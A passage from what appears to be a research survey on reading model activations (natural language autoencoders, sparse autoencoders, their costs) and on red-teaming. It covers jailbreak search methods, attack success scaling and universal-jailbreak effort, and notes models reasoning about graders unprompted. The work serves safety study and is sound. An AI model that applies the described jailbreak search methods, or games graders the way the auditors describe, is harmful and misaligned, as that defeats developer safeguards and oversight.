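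The researchers then train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, because they can't send a gradient back through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each earns a reward of −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², which is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. Training makes the higher-reward explanations more likely, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm-started version. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. The finished NLAs, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

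### Checking that the text carries meaning

The loss does not reward explanations for being readable or true, so the two models could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. Explanations do sometimes quote the passage, but they are under 500 tokens long and many of the passages are longer, so the verbalizer cannot be copying those in full.

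The explanations also became more informative during training, although some of the gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing one NLA with another.

In one causal test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then used the difference between the two results as a steering vector. The steering worked about half the time, and the model then usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

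A second experiment used an edit that did not name the desired answer, since any vector made from the word "mouse" might push a model to write "mouse". A user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

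### Why Claude answered in Russian

The NLA was most useful in Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. One of these messages mentioned vodka, which looked like an obvious trigger.

The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the conversation, and they suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in a second language. When the auditors replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

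They then looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. The explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer was naming languages at random.

The model seemed to settle on a language before the prompt justified the choice, so the auditors suspected a fault in its training. They guessed that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer a user's "real" language from faint signs and reply in it. The auditors later found training data that matched this description.

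Finding the data is by far the strongest of the three checks, because the auditors had predicted an unusual defect and the data had it. Counting languages uses the NLA's own output, so it can show that the explanations are consistent but not that they are right. The champagne test is independent of the NLA, but it rules out only one trigger. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would most directly test whether they caused the switching.

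A probe probably would not have led the auditors here, because they would first have had to suspect that the user's supposed nationality was involved. Anthropic has kept using the method, for example to check whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so, and to help auditors find planted motives. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers also used NLAs while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

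### Invented claims

The main weakness of NLAs is that much of what they produce is false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example from the couplet about the rabbit, where an explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" even though the prompt contained nothing like it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split the explanations for Opus 4.6 into separate claims and check each one against the text. The text supported 64 per cent of the claims about themes, 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, an explanation named a real chronicle of the right dynasty that the passage didn't mention.

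Because of these results, Anthropic's researchers trust an explanation's themes more than its details, and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, which were more often true. They check factual claims against the transcript and try to confirm important findings by another method. They also tried deleting claims one at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

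The rules are sensible, but repetition is weaker evidence than it may seem. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, and the same verbalizer reads them all, so it could easily repeat a mistake it tends to make. The measured accuracy also applies only to claims about the text. Auditors mostly care about claims about the model's internal processing, such as whether it is trying to mislead a grader, and those can't be checked against a transcript.

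Other NLAs do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four that Anthropic released for open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in these NLAs' explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the original text. Yet a judge model shown only an explanation and ten possible continuations of the text picked the right continuation 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

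One of their examples shows how an explanation can be both useful and wrong. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name for Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gets the structure right, with a person's "actual full name" at the end, but gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, though two of the surnames sound rather like Grizzell. A reconstructor could still get a good deal of information from this explanation.

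A claim that the text does not support can still be true of the activation. In the language-switching case, the most valuable claim was that the user spoke Russian, and nothing in the message supported it when it first appeared. A strict check against the text would have counted it as an error.

### A reader trained on false statements

In a 2026 study that Lek and colleagues cite, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested more directly whether good reconstruction keeps explanations accurate. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start. In the main experiment, they told Claude to write false statements related to the passage.

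| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as "plausible" here if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the passage. The NLA that started on false statements ended with almost the same reconstruction score as the normal NLA, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made this NLA very slightly more truthful, but it made the normal NLA much less truthful even as the reconstruction improved.

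The loss itself shows why this can happen. Take any rule σ that turns each explanation into a different one without ever turning two explanations into the same one. It might swap "dog" and "cake" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor reverses σ before reading, then

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = AR(*z*)

and the loss is exactly what it was before, although passages about dogs now get explanations about cakes. The loss can't favour the true version over the false one. What favours it is the starting point, since both models begin as language models that already use "dog" for dogs, and the warm start normally reinforces this. Zhang and Turner's warm start worked against it.

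*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point in philosophical terms. Reconstruction tests whether a text has enough information to pick out an activation. A text can do that and still describe the activation wrongly, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them accurately.

Training removes some kinds of nonsense. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start description with the same irrelevant sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 of its 780 steps. A sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation and takes up space in an explanation of limited length. False statements that vary with the passage can survive training because the reconstructor can learn to use them.

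The false explanations may also have succeeded partly because they contained a few true words. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and those words matter a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA that Zhang and Turner started only on the part of each description dealing with the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. If the true words do explain part of the result, the private-code theory is less necessary, but FVE is still not a good test of truth. A high FVE would be evidence that the last few words are right, and very little evidence about the rest of the explanation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, accordingly judges whether each claim is true of the activation, instead of passing or failing the whole explanation.

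It is unclear how far the result applies to larger models. Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and Zhang and Turner used 20,000 documents where Anthropic had used 100,000. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate about the text than either of theirs, despite a lower FVE of 0.61. This suggests that a more capable model or better training can improve accuracy, although the two teams graded claims differently. It is also another sign that a higher FVE does not necessarily mean more truthful explanations. However, a more capable reconstructor might also be better at decoding false statements, and only repeating the experiment on a large model would show which effect is stronger. No developer would deliberately start an NLA on falsehoods, but if a warm start went wrong by accident, the reconstruction score might not reveal it.

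### Attempts to make the explanations more accurate

The obvious remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing tried this on Qwen3-8B, using Claude Opus 4.8 to check each explanation against the text and several likely continuations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mostly by becoming vague. An explanation that had named a particular style of music might now refer to "musical qualities". Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps, after 500 ordinary ones, worked better. It made the checkable claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere, except that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected by steering. The reward can only cover claims that a judge can check, so it doesn't directly improve claims about internal processing.

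Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction test instead. The usual reward depends on the reconstructor's single best guess, so a true explanation can go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the verbalizer correctly describes it as horizontal. Left and right average to zero, so the best single guess is no better than it was without the explanation, and the verbalizer gets no reward. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the explanation shows that it came from "right", and the verbalizer is rewarded.

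On Gemma-3-12B, this cut the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78 to 61 per cent, with about the same usefulness. On two other models, it fell from 84 to 72 per cent and from 81 to 73 per cent. These are clear improvements, but most claims were still unsupported or contradicted on all three models.

More training does not reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their test scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the NLA got worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book had been written, while reconstruction kept improving. A developer who used the reconstruction score to decide when to stop would therefore have trained it for too long for these purposes.

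Some of their other results are more encouraging. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language from the NLA's explanations than from the text itself. The explanations apparently brought out information that the model held but could not report when asked. But Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model to read the transcripts might gain little from the NLA. Auditors of frontier models may not have a stronger model to use.

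Auditors most often ask why a model did something, and the evidence is weakest on that question. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tested whether the explanations could separate errors caused by the hint from errors the model would have made anyway. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements helped much. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If that is right, better verbalizers won't solve the problem, and auditors will have to change the prompt or the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes.

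## The computing cost of reading a trillion-parameter model

Most published work on reading activations uses models far smaller than the best current ones. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind released sparse autoencoders for models with up to 27 billion weights. Alibaba's collection, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), covers models with up to 35 billion. The largest open models have a trillion or more. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes what it took to record activations from one model of that size, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with about a trillion weights.

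### Six hours on eighty GPUs

Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on a single layer. It judged that even a first pass would need activations for 3 billion tokens, whereas smaller models might need only tens of millions. After compression, the activations filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.

A simple setup might process 100 tokens a second, which gives

3,000,000,000 / 100 = 30,000,000 seconds ≈ 347 days

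Goodfire's estimate of "over a year" is slightly too high. Its own system processed 14,000 tokens a second on one node, a server with eight GPUs (the chips that run most large models). One node would have needed about 60 hours, so ten nodes needed six, or roughly 480 GPU-hours in total. Even at $5 per GPU-hour, collecting the activations would cost about $2,400, not counting the autoencoder's training or the engineers' time.

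Much of the difference between a year and six hours comes from using more hardware, so the comparison exaggerates what the software achieved. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken nearly a week on the same ten nodes, at about 500 tokens a second per node. On that estimate, better software made the harvest up to 28 times faster.

Kimi K2 also needs less computing than its size suggests, because each token passes through only a few of its experts. A model that used a trillion weights on every token would need far more. All of Kimi K2's weights still have to fit in memory, which is why Goodfire spread them over eight GPUs.

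### Why fast inference software gets in the way

Researchers usually capture activations with a hook, a piece of code that saves a layer's output when the layer finishes. This is easy when a model processes one text at a time on one chip. But large models normally run on inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang, which rearrange the work to run faster. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) reports that standard vLLM offers no way to read or change important internal states, and presents a plug-in that adds one.

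Matching activations to their source text is difficult partly because the server merges tokens from many requests to keep the GPUs busy. Each layer receives one table of vectors with rows from unrelated texts, and the mix changes at every step. The server also splits long prompts into chunks, so the activations for one document arrive in several batches. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a tool for running probes on live traffic, recovers each row's origin from the server's scheduling records. Suppose a step includes three tokens from request A, which already has four processed tokens, and one from request B, which has nine. The first three rows then hold A's tokens 5 to 7, and the fourth holds B's token 10. An error in this bookkeeping could attach activations to the wrong tokens without causing a crash.

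Spreading the weights over several GPUs also makes activations harder to record. Each GPU computes part of a layer's result, and the GPUs then combine their parts. A hook that runs before this step records fragments, and one that runs afterwards on every GPU records duplicates. Goodfire captured the residual stream just after the MLP update, when the GPUs had already combined their results, so it didn't have to reassemble anything.

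Servers also record fixed sequences of GPU operations in advance and replay them, which makes it hard to insert a hook. These recordings mainly help when a model is writing text, and Goodfire avoided the problem by preparing all its text beforehand. A model can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel but has to write new tokens one at a time. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) saved activations while its models were writing, and took several weeks to months to collect about 3 terabytes. It used much less hardware than Goodfire, with three GPUs for the larger models, so only part of the difference in speed comes from the method.

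The remaining task was to move the data off the GPUs without pausing the model. In Goodfire's system, the GPU copies each activation to a reserved area of its own memory and continues computing. One background process moves the copy to the computer's main memory, and another sorts the rows by text, compresses them and writes them to disk.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that also works with pre-recorded operations. It slowed batch jobs by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent and a moderately busy live service by about 6 per cent. The connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine limits how fast activations can be collected. If they arrive faster than the connection can carry them, the operator has to slow the model down or discard data. Goodfire's single layer produced about 150 megabytes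 a second per node after compression. At that rate, sixty layers would produce 9 gigabytes a second, and the full harvest would fill 2 petabytes.

These tools are still somewhat fragile. In some vLLM models, a layer returns two vectors that must be added to get the residual stream. Khatri warns that a simple hook would save only the MLP update. A probe would then score the wrong vector. Khatri's software handles this case, but by default it does not run on a model spread over several worker processes.

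### Steering Kimi K2

Goodfire trained its autoencoder on the 3 billion activations. It then used the same modified server to steer Kimi K2, turning the resulting features up or down while the model wrote its reasoning. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes earlier sparse autoencoders that the company trained at a similar scale on DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight R1.

Goodfire argues that steering a model's reasoning is important because prompts generally change its output but not its underlying reasoning. That seems doubtful, since different instructions usually lead a model to write different reasoning. The demonstrations show that researchers can read and steer a trillion-parameter model at reasonable speed, but they are only examples and give little idea of how reliably the steering works or how much of the layer the autoencoder captures.

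### How the cost grows

A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each weight it uses, or about 54 billion for a model with 27 billion weights. A linear probe on every layer needs

2 × number of layers × width of the residual stream

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts the probe's computation at about 377,000 operations for Gemma 3 27B, but the calculation assumes 46 layers and a width of 4,096. The model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so the correct figure is about 667,000, or roughly one eighty-thousandth of the model's own computation. In an ordinary model, the number of weights grows with the square of the width, while the probe's size grows only in proportion to the width. Probes therefore need less computation relative to the model as models get wider.

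A sparse autoencoder with *n* features, reading a residual stream of width *d*, has about 2*dn* weights, and its encoder needs about 2*dn* operations per token. For Qwen3.5-27B, *Qwen-Scope* uses *d* = 5,120 and *n* = 81,920, so both figures are about 839 million. Each of the model's 64 layers needs an average of about 844 million operations per token, nearly the same as the encoder. Reading one layer therefore adds less than 2 per cent to the model's computation, but reading all 64 would roughly double it. Autoencoders for all 64 layers would have about 54 billion weights in total, twice as many as the model.

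Complete collections can be larger still. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, although the five models it covers have only about 44 billion parameters in total. An earlier collection for two smaller models took about 15 per cent as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind (2024). For tools that follow features across layers, McDougall and colleagues kept the computing roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grew with the square of the number of layers.

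NLAs need a lot of computing mainly because the verbalizer, which reads the activations, is itself a large language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that for Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. The finished NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Since the verbalizer is as large as the target model, describing one token's activation takes about 500 times as much computing as processing that token. Both amounts grow with the size of the target model, so the relative computing an NLA needs does not shrink the way a probe's does.

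| Method | Preparation | Cost of reading one token | Relative cost as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all layers | A set of labelled examples | About one eighty-thousandth of the model's own work (Gemma 3 27B) | Falls |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | For Kimi K2: 3 billion tokens, 33 TB and about 480 GPU-hours, plus training | About the same as running that layer (Qwen3.5-27B) | Depends on how many features the larger model needs |
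| NLA, one layer | For Gemma 3 27B: 576 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, plus the warm start | About 500 times the model's own work | Stays about the same |

The preparation figures are for different models and stages of the work, so they are only a rough guide. The compute needed for reading matters more for monitoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the NLA would write 5 million tokens of explanation. Long agent transcripts often exceed that length, so auditors have to sample tokens. In one test, the researchers read 50 tokens per reply and apparently missed suspicions that the model had openly written down elsewhere in the same reply. A developer could use probes, which need little compute, to choose which tokens the NLA reads, but the NLA would then be less likely to find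 problems that the probes weren't trained to detect.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A larger budget buys a larger autoencoder, but the returns diminish quickly. OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted this curve to autoencoders trained on GPT-4:

*L* = 0.09 + 0.056 × *C*^−0.084

*L* is the reconstruction error, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 1, and *C* is the computing power used to train the autoencoder, as a fraction of that used to train GPT-4. Ten times as much computing power shrinks the second term by only 18 per cent, and halving it takes about 3,800 times as much. If the curve held that far, an autoencoder trained with as much computing power as GPT-4 would still have an error of about 0.15. According to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), larger models also need more features to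 reach the same error with the same number of features active.

Researchers disagree about whether the constant 0.09 is a real limit. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometric Wall* that part of the error comes from the shape of the data. Activations may lie on curved surfaces, whereas an autoencoder builds its copy from a few straight directions. They fitted scaling curves to 844 autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and found that the geometry of a layer's activations predicted how much widening the autoencoder reduced the error. In experiments on artificial surfaces, the error fell more slowly as the autoencoder grew if the surface had more dimensions, and was larger at the greatest width tested if the surface was more curved.

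This is good evidence that some layers are harder to reconstruct than others, but weaker evidence of a hard limit. Only six layers in each model had autoencoders of enough different widths to estimate a floor. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that curvature may just mean a finer approximation needs more features, and that a constant in a fitted curve does not prove that no method could do better.

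Even the current error is hard to state. The same survey cites a report that autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in one middle layer, and warns against treating the various published figures as interchangeable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading a high score can be. In many models, a few enormous activation values cause nearly all the variance to lie along a single direction. If that direction holds a share *w* of the variance and the autoencoder copies it almost perfectly, then

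error outside the direction ≈ reported error / (1 − *w*)

Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance, but almost all of that variance lay along one direction. The other directions held only about 0.11 per cent of the total, and the autoencoders missed a third of that. Across the models tested, including one with 70 billion weights, the autoencoders missed between 12 and 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction.

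These autoencoders were fairly small, with four features per dimension, and Delisle and Tan trained them on activations from just 5 million tokens. Larger autoencoders trained on more data would probably miss less. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the error in the remaining directions by a third for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 per cent for the other models. The result still matters for a model like Kimi K2, because a high reconstruction score could come almost entirely from one direction.

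### Which costs engineering can reduce

Goodfire has largely solved the engineering problem of capturing activations for one layer of a trillion-weight model. Covering every layer would need far more storage and bandwidth. A developer that can afford to train such a model can probably afford that too, but outside researchers may not be able to.

The amount of compute an NLA needs depends partly on its design. Shorter explanations would reduce it, and so might a smaller reader, if one could learn to interpret a larger model's activations. Anthropic is working on versions that need less compute. Given the factor of 500, NLAs are still far from being able to read everything a busy model processes.

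The part that sparse autoencoders miss is a scientific problem as well as a computational one. McDougall and colleagues list among the open problems measuring how much they miss and how much it matters in practice. An evaluator can ignore the missing part if it is mostly noise, but it may include a rare feature that drives harmful behaviour. A low average error is weak evidence against this, because a feature that is seldom active contributes almost nothing to the average.

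## Searching for inputs that make a model fail

Adversarial testers can work from a model's outputs alone, so they avoid most of the work of recording and decoding activations. But they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so what they find depends heavily on how they search.

Every such search has a space of inputs, a judge and a method for choosing the next attempt. The space might contain single messages, whole conversations or images. The judge, which can be a person or another model, gives each reply a score *s* for how harmful it is. After *t* attempts, the tester has a record

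(*x*₁, *s*₁), (*x*₂, *s*₂), …, (*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

and can use it to choose the next input. Random search ignores the record, while better methods learn from it. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal now and a harmful answer later. A tester who tries each prompt only once will miss some that work.

### Experts, attacking models and gradients

Human experts use experience to choose what to try next. They can apply a trick that worked on one request to another, and some of their discoveries work on many models. They are also slow and expensive, and they tend to miss inputs that make a model fail but look like nonsense to a person.

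A language model can do the expert's job. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge model scores the reply. The attacker then sees the prompt, the reply and the score, and tries again. Most models refuse this kind of work, so the researchers first trained their attackers not to refuse.

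The third method uses gradients, so it needs the model's weights. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used a well-known version that adds a few arbitrary tokens to a prompt. A program uses the gradient to pick promising changes to those tokens, tests them, keeps the best one and repeats. Without gradients, a program can still generate many candidates and keep those with the best scores, but it usually needs more attempts.

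### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Panfilov and colleagues studied what happens to red-teaming when models become more capable than the people or programs testing them. They paired 22 attackers with 29 targets and tried four attack methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. For each pair, they used the success rate of the best method. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

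More capable attackers succeeded more often. Against any one target, success fell quickly once the target outscored the attacker. The researchers fitted a curve to each target, and the median curve was

log(*A* / (1 − *A*)) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

where *A* is the attack success rate and δ is the capability gap:

δ = log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − log(*t* / (1 − *t*))

Here *a* and *t* are the shares of exam questions that the attacker and the target answer correctly. When the two are equally capable, δ is zero and the attacker succeeds on 31 per cent of requests. Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to forecast the success of a human red-teamer, who they assumed would score 89.8 per cent on the exam. By their formula, the red-teamer would succeed on 64 per cent of requests against a target that scores 80 per cent, but on 11 per cent against one that scores 95 per cent.

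The forecast is less reliable than the fit. No humans took part, and an exam score is only a rough measure of skill at manipulating a model. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on the exam's social-science questions than on its science and engineering ones. The formula is also very sensitive near the top of the scale. If the target's score rose from 95 to 99 per cent, the predicted success rate would drop from 11 to 0.7 per cent, although a few faulty exam questions could account for part of such a rise. The forecast also excludes four early Llama models that were much harder to break than expected from their scores, probably because of how Meta had trained them.

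Field data show a much weaker link between capability and robustness. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a science exam with how well they resisted attacks written by people. Capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and with only around twenty models, even that weak link could be due to chance. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

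These results can be reconciled because the conditions differed. Panfilov and colleagues held the attacker fixed and made the target more capable. The people in AISI's data could keep adapting, and the models they attacked had very different defences. Attackers will also improve. A tester with access to a model about as capable as the target need not fall behind in the way the human forecast suggests. However, outside testers may not have such a model, or theirs may refuse to help.

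### Model size and computing power

To isolate the effect of size, Howe and colleagues mostly studied models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and not spam. This made it easy to tell whether an attack had worked. They used ten models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and several from the Qwen2.5 family, with up to 14 billion.

Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. When models classified film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time on the largest. For spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that involved comparing word lengths, size made no difference.

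The attacker's computing power had a much more regular effect. For all the models and attacks, the success rate rose smoothly as the attack ran longer. Developers can respond with adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attack the model and add the successful attacks to its training data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20. To reach a given level of robustness, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power.

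Howe and colleagues then asked how much more an attacker must spend when a developer spends more on this training. For a fixed success rate of 2 per cent, the relationship was roughly

attacker's computing ∝ (developer's computing)^*k*

with *k* below 1 at every model size. If *k* were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. Attackers therefore had the advantage, but it shrank as models grew, and the researchers think defenders could eventually come out ahead.

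That is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion weights. The study also tested only one kind of defence, while commercial services add filters and monitors. The training did not always protect against new attacks. When the researchers moved the added tokens to a very different position in the prompt, models of every size lost most of their protection.

### What happens as attempts multiply

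If each attempt at an attack has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls exponentially as *N* grows. Over a whole set of harmful requests, success grows more slowly. Panfilov and colleagues cite Hughes and colleagues, who found that success follows a power law in the number of attempts, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who showed how the exponential curves for single requests can add up to a power law.

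A simple case shows why. Suppose the requests differ in difficulty, with *p* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unbroken after *N* attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*N* d*p* = 1 / (*N* + 1)

About 9 per cent of requests have still failed to break the model after ten attempts each, and about 1 per cent after a hundred. The easy requests succeed early, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. A test that stops after a few attempts per request can therefore make a model look much safer than it would be against an attacker who keeps trying.

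*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the largest public test so far, a competition held in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, working as agents in 44 simulated jobs, to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the organisers had targeted.

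About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. Even at that rate, an attacker making independent attempts would have a 29 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 97 per cent chance in a hundred. The actual attempts were not independent, because participants learned from their failures and reused what worked.

After the competition, the organisers selected 4,700 attacks and replayed them on 19 models. One attack per behaviour made models fail on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours. With 10 to 100 attacks, most models failed on nearly all the behaviours. Two of the 19, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so the attacks carried over to new models. But the organisers chose these attacks because they had already worked, so the replay measures the transfer of known attacks. The models are also now well over a year old.

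Larger models had no clear advantage in resisting attacks either. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

### How much effort it takes to break safeguards

To track whether defences are improving, AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. A count of successes would treat a model that fails after seven hours the same as one that fails after ten minutes. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Its experts jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed a new attack and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

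This is progress, but the evidence comes from only two systems and the most heavily defended subject. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that month, Davies (2025) said that jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone can change an open-weight model or remove its filters, and its developer cannot patch the copies.

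More recent results are just as uneven. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four developers in June and July for the research group FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*. They started from 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers tried each combination on a few harmful requests in five subjects, dropped the weak ones and tested the rest on all 72 requests in a subject. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one subject.

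| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. FAR.AI warns in its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that finding no universal jailbreaks in these tests does not certify a model as secure.

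The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert tried half as many combinations. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46 per cent worked, compared with 1.8 per cent. Both searches still ranked the two models' weak spots in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across models and subjects. Random testing can apparently identify a model's weak spots, though it badly understates how weak they are.

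Grok 4.5 is newer than Grok 4.3 but was not safer in every test. An expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but random search found more in Grok 4.5 overall.

Timm and colleagues attribute the zeros for Claude and GPT to more than a year of work on layered defences. But the tests excluded methods that adapt to the target's replies, which tend to be the most effective on well-defended models. In February, AISI announced an automated technique of this kind that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. The best developers have made casual attacks much harder, but determined attackers can probably still get through. Other developers have progressed much more slowly.

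### Errors by automated judges

Hundreds of thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so researchers rely on automated judges. Timm and colleagues used a small language model to check each reply, and counted it as a success only if it complied with the request, was relevant and contained the expected harmful information. They then compared the results with human labels for 600 replies.

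The judge agreed with the humans 89.0 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones. These errors matter more than the overall agreement suggests, because they interact with the 75 per cent threshold. If a jailbreak really worked on 75 per cent of requests, and the judge made errors at these average rates, the measured success rate would be

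0.75 × 0.764 + 0.25 × 0.023 ≈ 0.58

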